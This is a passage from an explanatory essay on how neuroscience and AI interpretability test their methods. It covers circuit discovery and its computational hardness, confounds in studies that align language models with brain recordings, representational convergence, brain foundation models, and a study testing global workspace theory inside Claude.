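The new measurements predict the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring does, but they are averages over many trials. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn something within a minute, so no fixed map can explain how its behaviour changes from moment to moment. Simulations have improved too. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons most responsible for choosing common movements, and *From small brains to smart machines*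 describes a simulation that connects the worm's neurons to a simulated body and surroundings. *Connectomes*, a review, explains that modellers have to estimate the sign and strength of each connection from evidence other than the wiring map.

The worm is therefore a weaker warning to interpretability researchers than the chip. The worm was hard to understand partly because researchers lacked information that a neural network's weights would supply, whereas they already had a complete map of the chip.

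### Networks with planted circuits

Artificial networks are a more natural test for neuroscience's tools than a chip because they learn. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argued that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their tools work and should try them on artificial networks, which they can observe and manipulate perfectly. Lindsay and David Bau repeated the case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023) and added that the results would also help researchers understand the networks. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested one such tool, scores that measure how similar two systems' activity is, and found that the scores had limited power to identify a system's architecture.

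Nobody knows what procedure an ordinary trained network follows, but researchers can build a network that follows a procedure they have chosen. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. To reverse a list of five items, for example, an attention head must copy the item at position 5 to position 1, the item at position 4 to position 2, and so on. Because researchers know which head does the copying, they can easily check whether a circuit-finding method identifies it.

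*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six circuits from earlier research, some hard-coded and others discovered in trained transformers. It tested whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. The hard-coded circuits matched the ideal, which is a good sign for the tests because these circuits were known to be correct. The discovered circuits met the criteria to varying degrees. This result is harder to interpret, because the researchers who found them may have made mistakes, or trained transformers may not divide into circuits as neatly as hard-coded ones.

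Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. As a compromise, researchers can train a network in the usual way but penalise it whenever swapping its activations gives a different result from the chosen procedure. The resulting network has messier weights and a known circuit, though ordinary training might have produced a different circuit. Letting a network learn more freely makes researchers less certain of the answer they are checking against.

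### One behaviour, many explanations

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Imagine a network that receives two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ. It has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)
h₂ = max(0, b − a)
h₃ = max(0, a + b)
h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The network computes the score h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ and answers "different" if the score is above 0.5. Of the 16 ways to choose which hidden units to keep and which to set to zero, six give the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the six, h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, fail if either unit is removed. These two circuits have no unit in common. The first checks whether either number is larger than the other, while the second counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two.

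Meloux and colleagues report that exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for networks with random weights. Their own search, published in 2025, used small networks and logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm could fit the network perfectly, and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place.

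Explanations that agree on familiar inputs can disagree on new ones, so the choice between them can matter. If a is 2 and b is 1, the first circuit outputs "different", while the second circuit and the whole network incorrectly output "same". Better measurements can also help in choosing an explanation. On the input (1, 0), removing either circuit leaves the network's answer unchanged but lowers the score from 2 to 1, which shows that both contribute.

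Something similar happens in full-sized transformers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which paraphrasing the prompts for a task markedly changed the circuit that a standard method found. *Certified Circuits* itself aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the examples that define the behaviour change.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Checking every circuit soon becomes impossible as a network grows, because each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid checking them all. They studied networks made of ordinary layers of units, which every transformer also contains.

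Many of the most natural questions about a network's circuits probably can't be answered efficiently for every network. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on even one input is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem harder still, because even checking one proposed circuit may then take too long. Many of these problems remain hard when the network has few layers or the researcher accepts an approximate answer.

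More modest questions are tractable. Suppose a researcher only wants a working circuit with at least one unit whose removal would break it. The researcher can line up the network's units in any order and remove them from one end. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so removing some unit along the way must break it. Testing the halfway point shows which half of the line contains such a unit, and repeating this finds one among 1,000 units in about ten tests. The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary, but the researcher has identified one unit it needs.

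The hardness results concern the worst case, so a method that fails on specially constructed networks can still work well on trained ones. Engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems in scheduling and chip design. Adolfi and colleagues show that some circuit problems can be translated into forms for which good practical methods already exist. The small grammar circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama are another reason for optimism, although nobody has shown that they are the smallest possible.

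A researcher who relies on such methods may not know when one has failed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore studies automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. It is more realistic to guarantee something about a circuit over a limited range of inputs than to guarantee finding the smallest circuit for all inputs.

### Whether neuroscience's tools have the same limits

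The Transmitter's 2026 essay *Trading places* argues that these results should worry neuroscientists as much as interpretability researchers. It cites the complexity results, the localisation illusions of patching and editing, and cases in which a simplified summary of a network's activity describes familiar data well but fails on new data. It also notes that the microprocessor study showed nearly a decade ago that neuroscience's tools can fail on fairly simple machinery, and that neuroscientists still use them largely because they have nothing better.

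The essay is right that little of this depends on the system being artificial. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, made a similar argument about explaining minds from their physical workings. They proved that the task would be intractable even if researchers overcame every practical obstacle and sought only approximate answers. But the essay goes too far in calling the complexity barriers "insurmountable". For particular questions, the proofs rule out fast methods that always work, and researchers can still ask easier questions or use methods that usually work.

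Neuroscientists probably have more reason to worry than interpretability researchers. The halving procedure needs only about ten tests, but every test has to start from the same intact system. That is easy in a network but not in a brain, where silencing one area even temporarily can disrupt others, as it did in the zebra finches. Interpretability researchers can also plant a circuit in a transformer and check whether their method finds it before using the method on another transformer. Neuroscientists have no brain whose workings they already know, so they have to test their methods on networks, worms and chips and then argue that the results carry over.

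## Direct comparisons of brains and networks

Researchers can also compare a brain with a network directly. They give a person and a language model the same sentences, record activity in each, and measure how similar the recordings are. A voxel and an artificial unit have nothing obvious in common, so researchers mostly use encoding models or representational similarity analysis to relate the two.

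### Predicting a brain from a network

An encoding model is a formula that predicts brain activity from a network's activations. Suppose volunteers read 300 sentences in a scanner. A researcher runs the same sentences through a language model, takes the activations x₁ to xₙ from one layer, and fits a weighted sum for each voxel:

predicted activity = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Overfitting is as much a danger here as with probes, because each layer of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 1,600 activations. Researchers therefore usually use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They then predict the voxel's activity for held-out sentences and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

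Noise limits this correlation, as it did in the fMRI studies of personality. If a voxel's responses to two readings of the same sentences correlate at 0.25, a perfect prediction of its true response would correlate with either recording at only about 0.5, the square root of 0.25. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and an encoding model that scores 0.3 on this voxel has reached 60% of it.

### Comparing tables of distances

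Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids matching voxels to units at all. The researcher measures how different the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli are, does the same for the network, and compares the two tables. Here is an invented example with three stimuli:

| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
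| Dog and wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and hammer | 5 | 9 |
| Wolf and hammer | 4 | 8 |

Both systems put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between the tables is 1, but their units could still be completely different. A single neuron that fires at rates of 0, 1 and 5 would produce the brain's distances. The network must use at least two units, because with one unit the two smaller distances would add up to the largest, and 2 and 8 don't add up to 9. With only three pairs, the orders would match by chance one time in six, but a study with 243 sentences has 29,403 pairs.

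The methods can disagree because regression can predict a voxel well from a small part of a network's activity and ignore the rest, while a table of distances reflects whatever varies most, whether or not it is relevant. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a study of vision networks, notes that rankings of the most brain-like networks depend on the choice of measure.

### The high scores of 2021

Brain-Score turned such comparisons into a competition. The Transmitter describes it as a set of benchmarks, such as recordings from neurons, with a leaderboard of the networks that predict them best. Its creator, Martin Schrimpf, led the most cited comparison for language, published in 2021. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study tested 43 language models on three datasets. These were brain recordings from people reading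 short passages in a scanner, patients with implanted electrodes reading sentences word by word, and people listening to stories in a scanner.

GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best, and on one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained transformers also did surprisingly well, which the researchers thought might mean that the architecture itself was brain-like.

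Schrimpf's group later examined models of eight sizes at 34 stages of training. They report in *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) that a model's fit with the brain's language areas rises along with its knowledge of linguistic rules.

### How shuffling inflated the scores

The 2021 study had chosen its test sentences at random, so the encoding model could be trained and tested on different sentences from the same passage. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, whatever the person is reading. An encoding model can therefore predict the response to the third sentence of a passage from the responses to the second and fourth, as long as the activations indicate that the sentences come from the same passage.

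Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that gave each sentence a list of numbers recording only which passage it came from and which sentences were close to it, not its words. When the researchers chose test sentences at random, GPT-2 XL did not significantly outperform this baseline on any of the three datasets. When they held out whole passages or stories instead, the baseline's score fell to zero, as it should, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

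Some of the 2021 conclusions no longer held after the change. Models like GPT-2, which read only from left to right, no longer consistently predicted brain activity better than models that also use later words. On the passages, the layers that had looked most brain-like now looked least brain-like, and the middle layers looked most brain-like. But models that take context into account still predicted brain activity better than fixed lists of word vectors did.

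In *Open reviews* (2025), a response to an earlier draft, Samuel Nastase called the criticism of shuffling "unequivocally correct" but warned against applying it to the whole field. He found that most of the studies he spot-checked had already held out continuous stretches of data. The three datasets were also small and unusual, with five or ten people each and, in two cases, short or isolated sentences. Researchers had found the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity in better data, including scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95. Hadidi and colleagues say in the published version that many studies avoid these problems.

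I find Nastase's reply convincing about the correlation, but the correlation doesn't show that the brain predicts words.

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth replicated the finding with people who each listened to five hours of stories, and proposed another explanation. They suggested that models that predict words well may simply discover features that are useful for many tasks, including those the brain performs.

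### Sentence length, position and word meanings

Holding out whole passages doesn't remove simpler confounds. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, asked how much of GPT-2 XL's success on the passages they could reproduce with simple descriptions of each sentence. They calculated:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²(simple + GPT-2) − R²(simple)) / R²(GPT-2)

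R² is the proportion of variance in held-out brain activity that an encoding model explains. In an invented example, the simple description explains 3.0% of the variance, GPT-2 explains 3.2%, and the two together explain 3.6%. GPT-2 adds 0.6 points to the simple description, so the simple description accounts for the other 2.6 of GPT-2's 3.2 points, or 81%.

The passages came from two experiments, with these results for the trained model:

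| Description of the sentence | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its length and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT-2 XL, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100%. The network's activations reflect both without any training. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activations over the words of each sentence, and because those activations are slightly positive on average, longer sentences had larger totals. The network also receives a vector for each token's position, and even random position vectors produce similar activations for sentences from the same part of a passage. The high scores of untrained transformers are therefore poor evidence that the architecture is brain-like.

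The result for the trained model is less damning. Word vectors carry information about meaning, which a brain also has to represent when it reads. But a fixed vector for "bank" is the same whether the word means a riverbank or a financial institution, so most of the fit doesn't depend on combining words in context, which is what transformers are good at. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that context might matter more in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

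*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages. However, how surprising the words were did not explain which model layers best matched brain activity, which is evidence against word prediction as the main reason for the match.

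### Training on stories and training on code

If untrained networks score above zero, the useful question is how much training adds. In November 2026 Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small language models with the same architecture. Five learned from simple English stories, and the others from Python, C, assembly language or machine code, five models each. Three networks with random weights served as the baseline. These are the average correlations with brain activity, which are comparable only within a row:

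| Recordings | Random weights | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 243 sentences in passages | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| fMRI, 1,000 separate sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| fMRI, spoken stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes, sentences read word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the first two datasets, the story models clearly beat the code models, which did about as well as random networks. Someone who saw only the code models' score of 0.266 might have concluded that training on code teaches a network something brain-like. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference.

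Every story model also beat every random network on the first two datasets, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, mainly because there were only three random networks. Training more of them would be an easy improvement.

The result was the same for representational similarity on the 243 sentences. The story models' distance tables correlated with the brain's at up to 0.14, compared with 0.07 or less for the code models. But on a companion set of 384 sentences, the machine-code models did best, which is hard to explain with any simple account.

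Parra also checked whether the story models had an advantage only because they knew the words in the test sentences. Replacing every content word in the training stories with a consistent invented substitute did not lower the fit (0.115, compared with 0.107 for the original stories). Shuffling the words within each training sentence did not detectably lower it either. Training on English evidently helps, but these results give little reason to think it helps by teaching grammar.

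*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* likewise found that correlations with brain activity depended on training on human language and persisted under new measures of similarity.

### Whether a good fit shows a shared mechanism

Even if a study avoided every confound and reached the noise ceiling, the network might work quite differently from the brain. An encoding model succeeds if both systems track the same properties of a sentence, such as whether it mentions food, even when they compute those properties in different ways. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and called for more severe tests of networks as theories of the mind.

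Bowers and others have since made the same point about behaviour. One study found that people take longer over problems on which reasoning models write more tokens, and concluded that the models' reasoning was strongly aligned with people's. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this conclusion treats a correlation as causal. A problem with more steps will take more effort by almost any method.

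Simulations can test whether a comparison method picks the right network, because the researcher knows which network produced the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. It then generated artificial judgements from each network in turn and fitted all 20 to them. The network that fitted best was not always the one that had produced the data, even though that network was among the candidates. Flexible fitting is therefore even less reliable for brains, since none of the candidates is a brain.

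The same recordings allow a stricter test. Each visual area's activity resembles that of some areas more than others, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. *Only Brains Align with Brains* argues that a network layer that matches an area should also reproduce that area's pattern of resemblances. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test, and networks that had seemed equally good by the usual scores differed sharply on it.

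Defenders of brain alignment have also begun to test it by altering models, rather than only measuring correlations. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to become worse at predicting brain recordings while keeping their ability to model text. They did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that had kept their brain alignment. This is better evidence than a high alignment score because it suggests that whatever predicts the brain is also useful to the model, though it doesn't show that the brain and the model use it in the same way. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) recommends more work of this kind because researchers can alter these networks and observe the effects, even though the networks weren't built to explain the brain.

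### Whether capable networks converge

If networks resemble brains, it may be because any system that learns enough about the world ends up representing it in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

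Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from comparing which items different networks represent as similar. For example, a researcher could take 1,000 captioned photographs and list, for each one, the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly. The researcher could then list the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If, on average, two of the ten listed captions belong to photographs in the first list, the overlap is 20%, whereas chance would give about 1%. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap tends to increase as networks become more capable, even between vision networks and language models.

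A photograph and its caption describe the same scene, so a network that learns the structure of scenes from photographs and one that learns it from captions could place the same scenes close together. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses another explanation, that training favours simple representations. If few simple representations fit the data, different networks are likely to learn the same ones.

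Critics have since asked what exactly converges. The answer can depend on the measure, as the example of the dog, wolf and hammer shows. In both systems, the wolf is the nearest neighbour of both the dog and the hammer, and the shortest set of links connecting all three runs from dog to wolf to hammer. But the distances are not proportional. They are 1, 5 and 4 in one system and 2, 9 and 8 in the other, whereas doubling the first set would give 2, 10 and 8.

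*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) proposed an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which only local neighbourhoods converge. With scores corrected for chance, neighbour overlap still grew with network size, but a measure that compares the whole arrangement at once largely stopped growing. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) disagreed, finding that the links connecting all the items also converge and that agreement becomes much weaker only when the distances themselves have to match.

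A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argued that the February correction might have removed a real trend. Researchers often report the score of the best-matching layers, and how they correct that maximum for chance can itself eliminate the upward trend. Whether the whole arrangement converges therefore remains open, but the evidence that neighbours converge has held up.

Agreement between networks also doesn't prove that they have found the structure of reality. Parra's machine-code models arranged the English test sentences almost as consistently as the story models did (0.86 versus 0.90, where 1 means identical arrangements). Yet their activations varied along only about three directions, and they predicted brain activity no better than random networks. They had all learned from the same machine code and had apparently converged on an equally poor representation of English. *Representation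 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but notes that nobody agrees on what the representations are converging to.

### Foundation models of the brain

All these studies use networks trained for another purpose, but several groups now train large networks directly on brain recordings. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Weiler describes how Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford recorded the visual cortex of mice watching action films and trained a "digital twin" that predicts how the neurons will respond to new images. Researchers train such networks, called foundation models, on a lot of data and then adapt them to many tasks.

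The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in this approach, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink released or began building such models in 2026. That November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether networks that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

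There is good reason to expect the predictions to keep improving. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that populations of neurons follow collective patterns that are similar across individuals and that researchers can recover from different samples of neurons. A network can therefore learn about one mouse from recordings of another.

A good explanation can account for findings beyond those it was developed for. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of a theory of decisions in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Psychologists developed it to explain behaviour, and it later explained why the activity of some single neurons ramps up before a decision. A network that has only memorised which inputs go with which outputs could not be extended from behaviour to neurons in this way. The computer scientist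 Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald, in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". But Pavlick also thinks that a theory of how the network works would be a candidate theory of how people work.

The most promising use of a digital twin seems to be producing hypotheses to test in animals. Ablating parts of the twin could suggest a mechanism, but it learned from undisturbed brains and may respond to damage quite differently than a real brain would. Researchers would have to silence the corresponding neurons in a mouse and see whether the twin had predicted the result.

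The dispute about the body concerns what the recordings leave out. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with bodies and that neuroscientists often neglect this when they study one part of the brain. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* calls for models that include the full loop between brain, body and surroundings. A mouse running through grass changes what it sees with every step, which a mouse watching a film can't do. A digital twin trained on films might explain how the visual cortex responds to an edge, but it would need at least a simulated body to explain why the mouse turned to look at it.

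## A theory of conscious access tested inside a language model

Researchers can also take a theory of the brain and test its predictions in a network. The brain and the network don't need to have similar activity if the theory is about what a system does with information rather than what it is made of. Global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, is largely a theory of this kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that Claude fits several of the theory's predictions. Before publishing in July, the team at Anthropic discussed drafts with Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, and ran new analyses in response to their doubts.

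### Global workspace theory

People are unaware of most of what their brains do. A driver who is planning dinner can steer round a familiar bend and not remember it afterwards. In 1988 Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists largely of specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store, the global workspace, from which all the processors can read it.

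In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In their account, the workspace is a network of neurons with long connections, densest in the prefrontal cortex and a few other areas that combine information from many sources. The processors that read from it include those that produce speech, so people can report what they are conscious of.

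The theory predicts signatures that researchers can look for in a brain, one of which is ignition. A picture shown too briefly for anyone to notice causes a small wave of activity in specialised areas, which soon dies away. When a person does notice a picture, activity jumps after about a quarter of a second to a high level across much of the brain and stays there. At the threshold of being noticed, the same picture sometimes produces one response and sometimes the other, with little in between.

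Another signature is limited capacity. People absorbed in one task can fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit, and they respond late to a signal that arrives while they are still dealing with an earlier one. The theory also predicts broadcast, meaning that many processes can use the same contents. If you notice that it is raining, you can mention it, fetch an umbrella or work out that the match will be cancelled.

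### Access and experience

All of this concerns access consciousness, a term the philosopher Ned Block introduced in 1995. A mental state is access conscious if the person can freely use it in reasoning, speech and deciding what to do. Block contrasted this with phenomenal consciousness, which is the subjective experience of being in that state. In a condition called blindsight, people with brain damage can guess a light's location much better than chance while reporting that they see nothing. They clearly lack full access to the light, but their reports can't completely settle whether they also have no experience of it.

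Block worried that neuroscientists were studying access and calling it experience. They usually sorted trials by what people reported, so they would find the brain activity that makes reporting possible, even if people also had experiences too fleeting to report. Dehaene and Naccache reply that being conscious of something is simply having it enter the workspace, so there is nothing further to explain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this and test only for access.

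### Reading what a model could say

An experimenter can find out which contents are accessible to a person by asking, but a language model's answers are an unreliable guide to its processing. Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for internal states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, improves on the older logit lens, which applies the model's final table of weights directly to the residual stream in an earlier layer. The logit lens works well in late layers but often produces nonsense in early ones, where the model represents things differently.

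A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. The lens for one layer takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the residual stream at that layer.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in the stream at each token would alter the final layer's stream at that token and at every later one.
3. Average these tables over all the tokens and over 1,000 texts, each 128 tokens long.
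4. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average table and then apply the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In symbols:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all texts and all t′ ≥ t

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h(t) is the residual stream of token t at the chosen layer, h_final(t′) is the final stream of the same or a later token, W is the output table, and "norm" is the model's standard rescaling.

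The averaging separates a concept from whatever the model happens to be doing with it. Suppose that strengthening an internal direction for spiders has these effects on the scores of three words, using invented numbers:

| Text | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | +0.3 | +0.6 | 0 |
| A question about webs | +0.3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| A story about a cellar | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
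| Average | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

In the first text, the direction promotes "eight" more than "spider", but on average across the texts it promotes "spider" most. The difference would grow with more varied texts.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so some combination of these directions could reproduce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as everything that has the form:

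a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

The v's are lens directions, the a's are nonnegative coefficients, and k is usually at most 25. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the directions come from the vocabulary. An activation's J-space component is the closest such combination, and the remainder is outside the J-space.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the readings are mostly noise for roughly the first third of the layers. After that they show concepts related to the task, until the last few layers, where they show the next token. Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the work, cautions that this does not mean 10% of the model's dimensions or information.

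### Thoughts that never reach the page

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. Claude wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". When they asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, the lens showed "orange". A concept appeared less often when they told Claude to ignore it than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

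These readings might only reflect a computation happening elsewhere. To test this, the researchers measured an activation's components along two lens directions and swapped them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

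Swapping the "spider" direction took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the "spider" direction already contained a little of "eight", and the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built directions for the hidden concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer on 6%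 of trials.

The evidence for broadcast is less consistent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four questions, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would not have changed all four answers. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens directions for them are inaccurate.

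The network's MLP layers amplify these directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copies them from token to token. When the researchers switched off those heads, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate.

### What continues without the J-space

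Global workspace theory predicts that well-practised tasks don't need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with passages in Spanish that never named the language. They swapped "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space and gave Claude different tasks:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
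| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Eight passages gave much the same pattern. "Spanish" appeared in the lens output about equally often in all the tasks, so a word's presence in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it.

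Sometimes information appears in the lens only when Claude is asked a question that depends on it. When Claude continues a text with regular line breaks, it can break its own lines in the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. While it did so, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens. It answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When Claude was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

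To suppress the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Claude still wrote fluently. It judged whether reviews were favourable, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. But at the strongest setting, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets.

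Claude may have failed some tasks only because they are harder than others, which is the usual problem with a single dissociation. School arithmetic problems offer a partial check, because suppression did much less harm when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, though writing out the steps also makes a problem easier.

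It is also unclear which tasks should count as automatic. Performance held up on exam questions, which students have to think about, but dropped sharply on trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, for a language model, an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space. But with that definition, the theory's prediction about automatic tasks could never fail. The Spanish experiment is better evidence because the researchers could say in advance that continuing a text is what a language model has practised most.

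### Dehaene and Naccache's doubts

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They are especially struck that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it, which suggests to them that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible thinking. They also have several doubts, and mark in their commentary where Anthropic added analyses in reply.

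They objected that the draft did not demonstrate ignition. Contents should enter a workspace suddenly once the evidence passes a threshold, and not gradually. Anthropic tested this by giving the model a blend of two countries in sentences such as one about where someone's sister has always wanted to visit. They replaced the vector for the country's name with:

(1 − α) × (vector for country B) + α × (vector for country A)

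As α rose from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers shifted gradually from B to A. Starting around the layer where the J-space becomes readable, activations instead stayed close to those for one country, then switched abruptly to those for the other. With the most ambiguous blends, the country the model settled on varied from sentence to sentence.

The abrupt switch looks like ignition, but it appeared in the whole activation as well as in the J-space. Any network that has sorted its input into one category by its middle layers might show the same switch. Ignition in the brain also sustains itself, and nothing in this experiment corresponded to that.

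Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the J-space's capacity. It typically contains about 25 active directions, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. They suspected that many of the 25 were aspects of a single idea. In reply, Anthropic had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which of them appeared in the lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list was of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read just a few, including animals it had not reached yet. When the list changed to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

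The lens therefore seems to have been counting the many words that go with "animals" as separate items. Correcting for this brings the estimate closer to the human one, but comparing the numbers is still risky because a transformer's attention heads can retrieve an earlier word from the text after it leaves the J-space, whereas a person who stops holding a word in mind loses it. Anthropic also tested whether two tasks compete for space. Claude could hold two concepts at once but had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept, an interference that Dehaene and Naccache describe as moderate.

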